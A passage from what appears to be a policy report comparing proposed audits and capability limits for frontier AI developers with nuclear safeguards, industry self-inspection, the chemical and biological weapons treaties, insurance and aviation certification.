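Critics suspect the companies calling for limits want to keep competitors out. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) calls Amodei's plan a classic attempt to raise rivals' costs, because a burden Anthropic already carries becomes an advantage once the state imposes it on everyone. The American Conservative argues that only rich, established companies could afford the new duties. It reports that Anthropic has hired Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years, a sum few start-ups could match.

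The game gives this charge some support. Two companies that each earn 3 when both hold back and 1 when both compete could just as well be members of a price cartel, which competition law exists to prevent. A joint pause would have to be justified by a benefit to the public, and the companies' payoffs don't show whether there is one.

Anthropic's best defence is that a limit at the frontier restrains the companies that have reached it. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* would put its main duties on frontier developers, and The Decoder reports that it relies on thresholds meant to exempt less capable models. A start-up far below the threshold could keep improving its models while Anthropic paused. This defence works better for limits than for audits, whose fixed costs weigh more on a small company. It becomes less convincing as the technology gets cheaper, because Anthropic also proposes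 to move from computing thresholds to capability thresholds, which would bring smaller developers under the rules as they approached the frontier.

The design of the limit also affects whether the leader keeps its lead. Under a ceiling like the one OpenAI proposes, followers can catch up while the leader is held there. A waiting period like the one Amodei wants slows every company above the threshold equally, so the leader stays ahead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, considers Anthropic the current leader, which makes its preference for a waiting period easier to question.

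Trump made nearly the opposite charge when he asked why the industry's leaders would seek rules that would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy". The investor David Sacks similarly accused Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the American offices that issue driving licences. Kahn (2026) replied that many industries thrive despite safety regulation. The same rules can't both ruin the leading companies and entrench them, so at least one group of critics must be wrong about the effect.

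Karpf accepts that competition is pushing the companies towards recklessness, but he objects to letting them police themselves. OpenAI's plan does little to address this objection. Altman and Brockman gave the government no part in setting or enforcing their ceiling, and they want to raise it as the industry grows more confident in its own safety work.

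## Nuclear power: treaty inspectors and an industry that inspects itself

Nuclear companies have operated under both outside inspection and self-policing for decades. Firms that enrich uranium for power stations admit international inspectors under a treaty, even though they closely guard the design of their machines. After an accident in 1979 threatened the whole industry, American reactor owners set up an institute to inspect and grade one another.

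### How a treaty reaches a power company

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, is a bargain between five recognised nuclear-weapon states and the other members. The others promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept checks, called safeguards, on their civilian nuclear work. In return, they get access to peaceful nuclear technology, and the five promise to negotiate towards disarmament. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) carries out the checks.

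The treaty also gives supplier countries leverage. Members may not export nuclear material or specialised equipment to a non-nuclear-weapon state unless safeguards cover the material involved. A power company in such a state can therefore buy foreign fuel only if its government admits inspectors.

States, not companies, sign safeguards agreements with the IAEA. The agency's standard agreement, *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (INFCIRC/153), commits a state to accept safeguards on all nuclear material in peaceful use on its territory. The state makes its operators measure and record their material, and the IAEA takes its own measurements to check the state's accounts. In the United States, the U.S. Code's *Procedures for complementary access* requires inspectors and the officials with them to show their credentials to the owner or operator before they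 enter. If the owner refuses, the government can ask a court for a warrant. The IAEA cannot fine a company, but its board can report the state to the UN Security Council.

West Germany and Japan were reluctant to join on these terms, because American companies, based in a nuclear-weapon state, would have avoided the cost of inspection and the risk to their secrets. In 1967 President Johnson offered to open American civilian plants to inspection too, except where national security was at stake. *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement* (Powell 2002) calls this offer critical to winning over the two countries. Powell, then secretary of state, was asking the Senate to approve a similar offer, so he had a reason to overstate its effect. But his account fits the earlier inequality, in which a rule hurts a company less when it also binds its rivals.

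### Counting uranium around a secret

Inspectors check uranium as an accountant checks stock. Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 tonnes, receives 500 and ships 480, so it should have 120 tonnes left. If a count finds 119.9, 100 kilograms are unaccounted for. Measurement error could explain that gap if the measurements are only accurate to within 200 kilograms, so the inspectors report the gap and the margin of error together.

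The method works even when part of the plant is secret. At the state's request, the IAEA can draw a boundary around a commercially sensitive step and measure only what goes in and comes out. The agreement text in the NPT Briefing Book's *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026) contains several other protections for operators.

| What an operator may fear | Term in the standard agreement |
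|---|---|
| Inspectors leak its secrets | The IAEA may share details only with its board and with staff who need them |
| Design documents leave the site | Inspectors can read sensitive designs on the premises and leave them there |
| Inspectors wander through the plant | On routine visits they see only agreed "strategic points" and the required records |
| An inspector is hostile | The state can reject a named inspector, but repeated refusals go to the board |
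| Inspectors work unobserved | State representatives may accompany them but must not delay them |
| Visits disrupt production | Inspectors may not run equipment or give orders to staff |

Illinois has adopted for its AI audits the rule about reading documents on the premises, and Anthropic and OpenAI have each discussed escorts with evaluators. Escorts do less harm in a uranium plant than in an AI audit, because inspectors at the plant rely mainly on measurements.

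The agreement also caps routine inspection at 50 person-days a year for a reactor. For a plant that handles only low-enriched uranium, the kind most power stations use, the cap is 100 person-days plus 0.4 for each "effective kilogram", a unit that multiplies the uranium's weight by the square of its enrichment. A plant that ships 500 tonnes a year at 4 per cent enrichment has 800 effective kilograms of product, which allows 420 person-days. METR's six people at Anthropic would work about 1,300 person-days in a year. The nuclear inspectors can manage with fewer because their question is much narrower.

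### Iraq and managed access

Even accurate accounts of a country's declared uranium do not reveal plants it has kept secret. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors uncovered a large secret weapons programme in Iraq, which annual inspections of declared sites had missed almost entirely, according to the Congressional Research Service (2017). *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) finds that the early safeguards system repeatedly failed to detect undeclared sites, although each of the weapons programmes involved came to light or ended before it produced a bomb.

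In 1997 the IAEA's members adopted a model Additional Protocol to close this gap. A state that accepts it must also declare the buildings on its nuclear sites, the manufacture of centrifuge parts and research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit declared places on 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already inspecting the site. They can also ask to take environmental samples at places the state has not declared. The protocol is voluntary, and 148 countries had signed it by October 2017.

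Wider access put secrets at greater risk, so the protocol lets a state ask for managed access. *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement* describes the American version, under which staff can remove papers from offices, cover equipment, log off computers and, in exceptional cases, admit only one inspector to a room. Managed access must still allow the IAEA to establish credibly that the place contains no undeclared nuclear material or activity.

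AI inspectors could borrow some of these methods. An operator could hide customer data and unrelated projects while an inspector checked which computers were running a declared training job. A cloth over a centrifuge hides its shape but still lets a detector measure the uranium inside. In an AI laboratory, however, the code that a company most wants to hide may be the same code that shows whether it trained a model safely.

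The United States also kept a "national security exclusion", which lets it refuse inspectors access altogether and decide alone when to do so. Non-nuclear-weapon states have no such right. If the United States insisted on the same exclusion in an AI treaty, a laboratory with military contracts might be able to use it to keep inspectors away from much of its work.

### Inspecting the centrifuge halls

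A gas centrifuge spins uranium gas to separate the lighter atoms that sustain a chain reaction. Plants connect thousands of centrifuges in groups called cascades to make reactor fuel. The same machines, connected differently, can make fuel for a bomb, so the design is valuable both to competitors and to governments that want weapons. In the most notorious leak, A. Q. Khan, an employee of a Dutch subcontractor, took centrifuge designs to Pakistan in the 1970s, and Pakistan used them in its weapons programme.

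Operators of uranium enrichment plants did not want inspectors in their enrichment halls. In PNNL's *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a former IAEA negotiator recalls that the operator of the plant at Almelo in the Netherlands refused to let inspectors into the hall. They could work outside it, but from there they could not assure anyone that nobody was diverting uranium or enriching it too far. Walker (2017) reports in *The Hexapartite Safeguards Project* that such disputes delayed a standard approach to inspections for more than a decade.

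According to Menzel's *Safeguards Approach for Gas Centrifuge Type Enrichment Plants*, the Hexapartite Safeguards Project began in November 1980 with the IAEA, Euratom (the European nuclear inspectorate) and six countries that had centrifuge technology: Britain, West Germany, the Netherlands, the United States, Japan and Australia. The first three jointly owned the enrichment company Urenco but could hardly agree among themselves. Walker found that by late 1981 the British and West Germans feared the Dutch would make their own deal with the inspectors for the enrichment plant at Almelo.

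In early 1983 the project settled on "limited-frequency unannounced access". Inspectors do most of their work outside the halls, where they weigh and sample the cylinders of uranium that enter and leave. Between four and twelve times a year, depending on the plant's size, they also ask without warning to enter a hall, and the operator must admit them within two hours. They follow an agreed route and look for changes in the pipework. *Gamma techniques for IAEA (International Atomic Energy Agency) safeguards* explains that the project also recommended a "go/no-go" test of enrichment. The detector shows only whether the uranium in the pipes is enriched above the permitted range, which reveals less about the machines than an exact reading would.

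In two hours, an operator can cover a sensitive part but cannot rebuild a cascade, so the inspectors can conclude that the hall is not making highly enriched uranium when they visit. Their confidence about the rest of the year depends on how often they come. With twelve visits a year on random days, a plant that switched to bomb fuel for 30 days would have a 64 per cent chance of being visited in that time. With four visits, the chance is 29 per cent. The visits are less useful for catching extra low-enriched uranium made from undeclared material, because the pipes would look normal.

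The companies gave up a complete ban on inspectors entering but kept their designs largely hidden. Their governments were already bound to accept safeguards, so the talks were about how inspectors would work, and keeping them out for good was not an option. The rule was also meant to apply equally to every holder of the technology. The case is encouraging about protecting secrets but discouraging about speed, since even governments with a treaty duty and a shared interest took more than ten years to agree.

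### The utilities' own inspectorate

The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979 showed American utilities how much they depended on one another. The plant's other reactor, which was undamaged, did not restart until 1985. The cleanup cost about $1 billion, and the owner had only $300 million of property insurance. Utilities across the country faced new rules and a more hostile public. Joseph Rees's book on what followed, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), takes its title from the idea that one bad operator could ruin the whole industry.

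The utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) before the end of 1979. Its teams, which include experienced staff from other utilities, visit each plant roughly every two years. They watch operators at work, examine maintenance and training, and discuss their findings with the utility's chief executive. INPO then grades the plant from 1 (best) to 5 (worst).

The grades are confidential, but the industry's chief executives see them. Rees describes an annual meeting at which INPO's president showed the executives every plant's grade by name. Executives whose plants had the top grades received congratulations, while those whose plants had the lowest had to sit among colleagues who knew that a failure at one of those plants could shut down their own.

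Poor grades also cost owners money, because Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer owned by the utilities, takes them into account when it sets premiums. It also requires its members to belong to INPO. If an accident is large enough to exhaust the first layer of insurance, federal law makes every owner pay a share of the remaining cost, which can reach about $150 million or more per reactor, whichever plant caused the damage.

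American reactors produced less than 60 per cent of their potential output in 1980 and about 90 per cent by the early 2000s. INPO probably helped, but regulation also became stricter and equipment improved in the same years. The system also failed at times. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a hole almost through the lid of the reactor vessel, which neither INPO nor the federal regulator had caught.

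### The shutdown at Peach Bottom

The hardest test of INPO's influence was at Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant run by the Philadelphia Electric Company. For years INPO criticised the plant's management in private, but the company changed too little. On 31 March 1987 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) ordered the plant to shut down after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty.

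INPO then told the company that its senior managers were at fault and that its recovery plan was inadequate. The criticism became public in early 1988, and the chairman and president left within months. The first reactor did not restart until 1989. The NRC also fined the company $1.25 million, which was very little compared with the cost of having two large reactors idle for about two years.

Peach Bottom suggests that embarrassment works on chief executives who care what their peers think, and that the rest need a regulator that can shut down the plant. Rees reaches a similar conclusion about INPO as a whole, that executives took its private warnings seriously because ignoring them might mean dealing with the NRC next. The NRC also benefited from INPO's experience of running reactors, without which it would have found it harder to judge a company's management.

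INPO gave reports to the NRC on the condition that the agency not release them, and in 1992 a federal appeals court let the NRC keep them secret. Managers may speak more freely to inspectors when the reports are confidential, but outsiders can't tell whether INPO's grades are fair.

### What carries over to AI

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of the comparison point out that AI has many ordinary uses, is hard to detect, changes quickly and comes largely from private developers. Hatz replies that a comparison can still be useful when it shows which nuclear methods would fail if applied to AI.

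Inspectors can detect missing uranium by checking a plant's stock against its accounts. This is one method that would fail for model weights, because copying a file leaves the original in place. An inspector could find every declared copy of a model and still not know whether someone had stolen another. Baker adds that uranium and plutonium are unusually easy to track because they are rare and radioactive.

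Computing time is more like uranium, since a chip that spends an hour on one job can't spend it on another. Suppose a data centre has 100,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. In a 30-day month, it has 72 million chip-hours to account for. A training run of 10²⁵ operations, the EU's threshold for systemic risk, uses about 7 million. If an auditor can explain all but 3 per cent of the centre's time, or about 2 million chip-hours a month, a hidden run of that size can't fit into one month, but a company could spread it over four. As with Iraq, the accounts also wouldn't cover an undeclared data centre.

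An inspector would first need a reliable list of the hardware. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) compares 24 IAEA tools with possible AI equivalents and rates such inventories as hardly feasible for now, because no central body has the power to demand them. A shared database of public information about models and hardware looks much more feasible, since nobody needs the companies' permission to build one. Baker is more hopeful about the longer run and recommends starting with a limited system, because the strongest nuclear checks all grew out of weaker ones.

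Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, answers three common objections to an IAEA for AI. One is that governments disagree about the danger. He replies that the leading states already agree to a remarkable degree and that evaluations will supply more evidence. That reply has held up poorly, since by late 2026 evaluators had gathered a good deal of evidence without persuading President Trump.

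Another objection is that software is intangible. Belfield answers that training a frontier model still requires huge, expensive data centres, and that by 2030 one run might draw five gigawatts of power. This is a good argument for inspecting training, but it applies much less to copies of a finished model. He concedes that his proposals would lose much of their appeal if developers learned to train with far less computing power or to spread the work over many sites.

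He rejects the charge that the IAEA has failed, saying that most assessments find it remarkably successful. The record since the Additional Protocol supports this claim better than the earlier record does. But detection alone doesn't stop a determined state. The IAEA found discrepancies in North Korea's nuclear declaration in 1992, and North Korea still tested a bomb in 2006.

Competition would also make INPO's methods hard to apply to AI. In the 1980s most utilities had regional monopolies and could share safety lessons without losing customers. AI developers compete for the same customers and researchers, so few would welcome a rival's engineers on an inspection team. They can cooperate in ways that require less access. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models and published the results, but neither let the other's staff examine how it operated. One AI developer's failures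 can also hurt the others to some extent, since OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face brought political pressure on the whole industry. The larger difference is that no American regulator can shut down a frontier developer's data centre as the NRC shut down Peach Bottom.

### Could insurers demand audits?

Insurers might supply some of the missing pressure if developers or their customers needed cover and could get it only after an audit. So far, many insurers have instead been reluctant to cover AI. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from business policies, though AIG said it had no immediate plans to do so. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts forms for much of the American industry, made standard wording available to insurers that want to exclude generative AI from general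 liability cover.

These exclusions mostly affect companies that use AI. A bank that loses cover for its chatbot's mistakes may ask the supplier for proof that the system is safe, which gives the supplier a reason to hire an auditor. Some insurers already tie cover to such checks. In 2025 Armilla began offering policies, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, to customers whose AI systems it has assessed. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up co-founded by a former Anthropic employee, combines a safety standard for AI agents with audits and insurance.

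Such policies cover products that ordinary businesses use, so insurers have little reason to examine an unreleased model that a developer uses only in-house, where the Hugging Face attack began. The sums are also small for a frontier developer. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks, although one of the newspaper's sources put the figure much lower. A month earlier, Anthropic had agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a single copyright case. Both companies had considered using investors' money to meet future claims, according to the same report.

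An insurance discount would not change much. Suppose a developer pays $50 million a year for insurance and a good audit cuts the price by a fifth. The developer would save $10 million, which is half the audit's $20 million direct cost in the earlier inequality and a fortieth of the $400 million it might lose through delay. An insurer could therefore persuade a company that was already inclined to accept an audit, but is unlikely to persuade one to accept a capability limit.

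Utilities had much stronger reasons to satisfy their insurer, partly because the law requires them to carry insurance. Cristian Trout's *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) proposes a similar duty for AI developers, and strict but capped liability for catastrophes. Insurers would then have a reason to watch developers closely, although they would have to price disasters that have never happened. For now, an American developer that does not want an insurer's audit can go without the policy and keep training models.

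## Chemical makers said yes to inspectors, drug makers said no

In the 1990s, American chemical companies asked the Senate to let international inspectors into their plants. Refusing would have hurt them more than refusing an insurer's audit now hurts an AI developer, because many of their foreign customers were joining a treaty that restricted trade with countries outside it. A few years later, American drug and biotechnology companies faced a similar demand and fought it.

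### What a chemical company declares

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in April 1997, bans the production, storage and use of chemical weapons. It also covers ordinary factories, because some ingredients of nerve agents and mustard gas are used in pesticides, inks and flame retardants. Companies report to their own government, which passes the figures to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. Each year, governments declare past activities and those they expect at the most sensitive sites in the year ahead, according to the OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026).

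| Group | Chemicals | Usual threshold for a declaration | US sites expected in 1997 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Weapons and direct ingredients with little or no commercial use | 100 grams a year for research or medicine | 11 |
| Schedule 2 | Direct ingredients with some commercial use | 1 tonne for most | Fewer than 35 |
| Schedule 3 | Ingredients with wide commercial use | 30 tonnes | About 100 |
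| Other organic chemicals | Many ordinary industrial products | 200 tonnes, or 30 if they contain phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | Up to 1,800 |

Senator Joe Biden, who supported the treaty, gave the site numbers at a Senate Foreign Relations Committee hearing two weeks before the treaty took effect; the hearing record is *Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997). Plants in the last group file a short form that gives their location and rough production volume but doesn't name their products. Oil refineries, breweries and makers of plastics or explosives are exempt.

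### A visit to a chemical plant

Inspectors come to confirm that a declaration is accurate and that nobody is making Schedule 1 chemicals on the site. At a Schedule 2 plant, the OPCW gives the government at least 48 hours' notice and its team can stay for up to 96 hours. At Schedule 3 and other organic chemical plants, it gives 120 hours' notice and the team can stay for 24 hours. Government officials escort the inspectors, and plant staff brief them, show them around and let them check the relevant records. The inspectors may ask for samples, which they usually analyse on the spot with portable instruments.

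A "facility agreement" between the government and the OPCW can settle in advance how many inspectors enter, which rooms they see and whether the equipment is running. William Reinsch, the Commerce Department official who was to manage inspections of American companies, told the senators that companies would help prepare these agreements and attend the negotiations. As with nuclear inspections, the government could reject individual inspectors, and officials would need a search warrant if a company refused entry.

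The OPCW carried out 241 industry inspections worldwide in 2019, the last year before the pandemic disrupted its work. Reinsch expected about 40 a year in the United States. The treaty caps visits to plants in the largest group at 20 a year in any one country, so with 1,800 such plants, each would have about a 1 per cent chance of a visit each year. Biden compared the chance of an inspection for Ralph Johnson of Dixie Chemical, a Texas company, to winning the lottery. Johnson feared that a visitor could copy a process just by seeing the layout of the equipment or the temperatures.

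Those odds wouldn't reassure AI developers, because so few companies train the most capable models that an inspectorate could visit all of them every year, and would probably want to.

Kathleen Bailey of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a government weapons laboratory, gave the senators a better reason to worry. In a mock inspection of a rocket-propellant plant, a team took samples outside the building and learned classified information from them, including what was in the propellant and much about how the plant made it. Traces left in the instrument used to analyze the samples could reveal the same secrets even after cleaning. Reinsch replied that government escorts had procedures to limit what the instruments showed. The Senate later required that samples from American sites stay in the country, and a 1998 law let the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds.

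Bailey was mainly worried about challenge inspections, which any member can request if it suspects another of cheating. The OPCW's executive council can block a request only by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours. No member requested a challenge inspection in the treaty's first 25 years. In *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (2026), Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari observe that countries tend not to use such powers when the suspect has a powerful ally.

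### Why chemical companies wanted the treaty

The Chemical Manufacturers Association represented 192 American companies and had worked with negotiators for about 20 years. At first it shared many of its critics' fears. In 1989 Will Carpenter, an industry leader from Monsanto, said that "a good treaty means significant losses of information that we consider confidential." In 1997 the association's president, Frederick Webber, told the Senate that this was no longer its position. Its experts had helped to write the rules for records and inspections and had put them through repeated "live-fire tests". Trial inspections at working plants let companies find out what inspectors could learn while negotiators could still change the treaty's text.

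The industry also needed to repair its reputation. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide subsidiary's pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Around the end of the 1980s, the public learned that Western companies had supplied chemical weapons programmes in Iraq and Libya. Fighting inspectors at that point would have made the association's members look as if they had something to hide. The Heritage Foundation's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* still suggested that the association's motive was to sell more dangerous chemicals to countries like Iran. Webber was outraged and pointed to the association's long support for strict American export controls.

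Those controls gave American companies another reason to support the treaty. These companies already worked under some of the world's toughest rules, and Webber said the treaty would make other countries do what the United States was already doing, which would put foreign rivals under similar rules.

Companies in countries outside the treaty would lose trade. From 2000, members could not trade Schedule 2 chemicals with non-members, and they could export Schedule 3 chemicals to non-members only with a guarantee about how the chemicals would be used. The Reagan and Bush administrations had insisted on trade penalties to put pressure on hostile states. *Industry strongly supports CWC*, from the White House Working Group on the Chemical Weapons Convention, warned that those penalties would hit American companies if the Senate rejected the treaty. The treaty would take effect even if the Senate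 rejected it, because enough other countries had already ratified it.

In September 1996 the association estimated that the ban on Schedule 2 trade would affect about $600 million a year in American exports. At the hearing Webber corrected this to $500–600 million in exports and imports combined. The association had based the new figure on government and industry data on trade in those chemicals, so the figure covered trade exposed to the ban, some of which might have survived. Senator Jesse Helms, the committee's chairman and an opponent of the treaty, said that in March the association had put lost sales at no more than $227 million. He added that a single pesticide, amiton, made up more than half of the new figure and went almost entirely to countries that had not ratified the treaty. Webber did not have the numbers and promised an analysis, but the committee had not received it when the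 record went to print.

Even $600 million was only 1 per cent of the industry's $60 billion in yearly exports. But the burden of joining was also small. Only about 200 American facilities would have to both file reports and accept routine inspections, and the association's members owned most of them.

Helms objected that the association did not represent the thousands of other companies the treaty might affect. He quoted Donald Rumsfeld, a former defence secretary, who had argued that big companies cope easily with regulation, which helps keep smaller ones out of the market. Critics now say the same of AI companies that ask for limits. But the treaty's thresholds spared most small firms, and the main small-business federation denied opposing it, according to *Business backs the CWC*, a page published by the Federation of American Scientists. The Senate approved the treaty on 24 April 1997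 by 74 votes to 26, seven more than it needed.

### The drug makers' objections

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans germ weapons but has no formal means of monitoring compliance (Tucker, 1998, *Strengthening the BWC*). In 1995 its members began negotiating a protocol to add some. Under it, governments would declare their most relevant laboratories and factories, and international teams would visit some of them and investigate suspected violations.

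Drug and biotechnology companies feared losing trade secrets, which are unusually easy to steal in their industry. A thief who takes a few cells of a microbe bred to make a drug can grow as many more as he wants, whereas a sample from a chemical plant may reveal part of a process. The companies also feared false accusations, since a vaccine factory has much of the equipment a germ-weapons programme needs. Bailey told the senators about a Russian team that visited an American drug company and announced at the door, in Russian, that the company was involved in making biological weapons. The American press did not pick up the story.

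PhRMA, the drug industry's trade group, mainly opposed routine visits, which would send inspectors to companies that nobody suspected of anything. According to a paper on the website of the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation (2016), PhRMA and the Federation of American Scientists found some common ground on managed access, with rules borrowed from the chemical treaty. Under these rules, the host government could protect secrets but would have to make every reasonable effort to answer inspectors' questions in another way.

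### Who killed the biological protocol?

On 25 July 2001, Ambassador Donald Mahley told the negotiators in Geneva that the United States could not support the 218-page draft. The talks worked by consensus, so the US objection was enough to stop the draft. The session ended in August without agreement even on a final report, according to the Acronym Institute (2001). In December the United States proposed ending the group's mandate, and angry delegates suspended the conference.

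Mahley gave reporters his reasons the same day, as recorded in the U.S. State Department's *Mahley News Conference on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001). He said the visits would not let anyone judge whether a country was complying and would put military and business secrets at risk. When a reporter asked about lobbying by drug companies, he denied that it had decided the matter but called the cost to industry "a component" of the decision.

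Evidence supports his denial, though an official would be expected to make one. The United States had held since 1991 that nobody could verify compliance with the biological treaty, and Mahley had raised the same objections when he was President Clinton's negotiator. The industry had also lost at least one argument with that administration. Seachrist reported in the trade publication BioWorld that the heads of three drug, biotechnology and animal-medicine associations asked the White House to withdraw an American discussion document and offered to help write a better one. They heard nothing for six weeks, and then the American delegation submitted the document anyway.

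Ward (2004) argues in *The BWC Protocol* that the talks would have failed even without the American announcement, because some other governments wanted to weaken the convention. European governments disagreed with Washington about the draft. Mahley acknowledged that they thought it would do more good than harm, despite the faults they saw in it.

The drug companies' opposition probably made it easier for the government to reject a protocol it didn't want. Their support might not have changed the government's mind, since officials also wanted to protect secret work on defences against germ weapons. But the protocol would have needed 67 votes in the Senate, and no one in the drug industry was going to ask for them as Webber had.

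### Which industry do AI developers resemble?

AI developers' secrets are more like drug makers' than chemical makers', because model weights, like a live culture, are easy to copy once stolen. Inspectors at chemical and centrifuge plants can do their work without seeing the most valuable secrets, but AI inspectors may not be able to.

AI inspectors would also have a harder time knowing what to look for. Chemical inspectors check whether a particular substance is present. Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out that AI inspectors would have to judge whether a capability is dangerous, when the same chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon. They would also need to rewrite their procedures as the technology changed, whereas the chemical treaty's procedures have stayed largely the same since 1997. Inspectors at the OPCW and the IAEA earn about $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior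 engineers at AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

Large training runs are at least easier to find than germs. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reports that software has identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic. Nobody has systematically tested it against a company that disguises its work. Even without disguise, most of its alarms could be false. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 of 1,000 computing jobs are undeclared training runs and the software is right 95 per cent of the time about both those runs and the other jobs. It would flag nine or ten of the training runs and about 50 of the other jobs, so about five in six alarms would be false.

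Confidence in chemical inspections also has limits. Syria joined the treaty in 2013 and declared its weapons. The OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (March 2026) reported that only 7 of 26 problems with Syria's declarations had been resolved and that more than 100 places might have been involved in its weapons programme. Chemical companies could accept an imperfect system because they had little to fear from a hidden military site in Syria. An AI developer would worry much more about a hidden training run, since it might belong to a competitor.

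AI developers look more like the chemical companies in their willingness to help write the rules. Anthropic and OpenAI have published proposals for regulation, and METR and Redwood's summer pilot at OpenAI resembled a small trial inspection. The drug industry prepared much later, in 2004, when its experts worked with CSIS, a Washington research institute, to draw up detailed plans for trial inspections. The draft had failed three years earlier. Early trials help both sides, but they also give companies more chances to weaken the rules.

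Neither industry's response is strong evidence of whether AI developers would accept capability limits. The chemical treaty banned weapons that Webber's members did not sell, and the biological protocol would have left legitimate drugs on the market. But a limit on training or release would restrict a frontier developer's main product. The chemical companies' support is much better evidence that AI developers might accept inspectors than that they would accept a limit.

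For now, staying outside an AI treaty would harm American developers about as little as rejecting the protocol harmed the drug companies in 2001. The drug companies lost no foreign customers when their government rejected it, and the veto left no group of members to shut them out. Europe can already make market access depend on its own rules, but no AI treaty restricts trade with non-members. Governments could introduce such a restriction by withholding advanced chips from countries that stayed out, though this would put little pressure on the United States unless its allies were willing to do it.

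## Aviation: permission to fly and the limits of self-inspection

American drug companies could refuse foreign inspectors and keep their customers. Aircraft makers and airlines can't, because an airline needs a series of official permits to carry paying passengers, including one from each foreign country it serves.

### Who gives permission

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency founded under the Chicago Convention of 1944, sets minimum safety standards. According to the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), these are presumptively binding on the countries that signed the convention. National regulators, rather than ICAO, issue the permits.

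| Permit | Who needs it | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| Type certificate | The manufacturer, for each design | Airlines can't put the design into service |
| Production certificate | The manufacturer, for its factories and quality checks | Officials must inspect every aircraft separately, which makes mass production impractical |
| Airworthiness certificate | Each aircraft | It can't fly, so no airline will take delivery |
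| Operator's certificate | The airline | It can't carry paying passengers |
| Foreign permit | The airline, from each country it serves | It can't fly there |

Countries generally accept one another's certificates if the issuing country meets ICAO's minimum standards. Airport Technology quotes a rule that aircraft and crews whose certificates record a shortfall may fly abroad only with the permission of each country they enter.

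In 1999 ICAO began audits to find out whether national regulators do their job. FlightGlobal reported that the results were essentially confidential at first, but later went to every member state. In March 2006 the aviation chiefs of 153 countries agreed that, from March 2008, ICAO would name on its website any member that refused to publish its results, according to FlightGlobal. ICAO can embarrass a negligent government this way. It can't ground that country's airlines, but other governments can.

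The United States started its own checks after a foreign airliner crashed in New York in 1990, according to an FAA order. The FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* explains that the agency rates countries, not individual airlines. It assesses eight things, including a country's aviation laws, its inspectors' training and whether they get safety problems fixed. Countries that meet ICAO's standards are in Category 1, and those that don't are in Category 2.

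### Mexico loses its rating

On 25 May 2021 the FAA moved Mexico to Category 2. Mexican airlines could keep their existing flights to the United States but couldn't add services or routes, according to the FAA's *Federal Aviation Administration Announces Results of Mexico’s Safety Assessment* (2021). American airlines could no longer sell seats under their own names on Mexican-operated flights.

The FAA described the faults only in general terms. Airline Pilot Central's *Why Did FAA Downgrade Mexico's Aviation-Safety Rating?* cites a Wall Street Journal report that Mexico's regulator, the Agencia Federal de Aviación Civil (AFAC), had too little legal authority and that its staff were poorly trained and paid. The FAA made no finding against any airline, as the low-cost carrier Volaris stressed in *FAA action pertains only to AFAC*. But Volaris could not add new aircraft to its American permit,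 and Aeromexico could not fly its newly delivered planes to the United States.

A tourism council and a university research centre estimated losses from the downgrade at $460 million and 2.3 million passengers by August 2022, according to Aviación al Día (2022). The head of Mexico's air transport chamber told Skift (2023) that the losses were more than $1 billion. Both figures come from industries that wanted the rating back and depend on assumptions about how fast the airlines would otherwise have grown.

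Market shares are firmer evidence. Mexican airlines' share of traffic between the two countries fell from 32 per cent before the downgrade to about 27 per cent in the first half of 2023, according to Argus' *Mexico regains top aviation safety rating* (2023). Airgways' *EEUU domina mercado de México* (2022) reported that American Airlines' share rose from 12 per cent in 2019 to 21 per cent in early 2022. The downgrade doesn't explain all of the shift. Mexican airlines carried 31.8 per cent of Mexico's international traffic in 2019 but only 22.3 per cent in the first four months of 2021, before the FAA acted, according to figures in Mexico Business News' *Mexico’s Category 2 Safety Rating Continues to Harm Aviation*. Their share had recovered slightly a year later.

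### Twenty-eight months to recover

After the U.S. downgraded Mexico's air safety rating, Mexico's deputy transport minister expected a "relatively quick and easy process" to recover it, according to a Reuters story in Lincoln Daily News, *U.S. downgrades Mexico air safety rating, offers assistance*. His ministry promised to recover the rating within four months. A year later, Mexico reportedly failed a technical review. An official said Mexico had fixed 28 known problems but the FAA had found more than 20 new ones, according to a report relayed by Mexico News Daily's *Mexico continues to fall short on aviation safety*.

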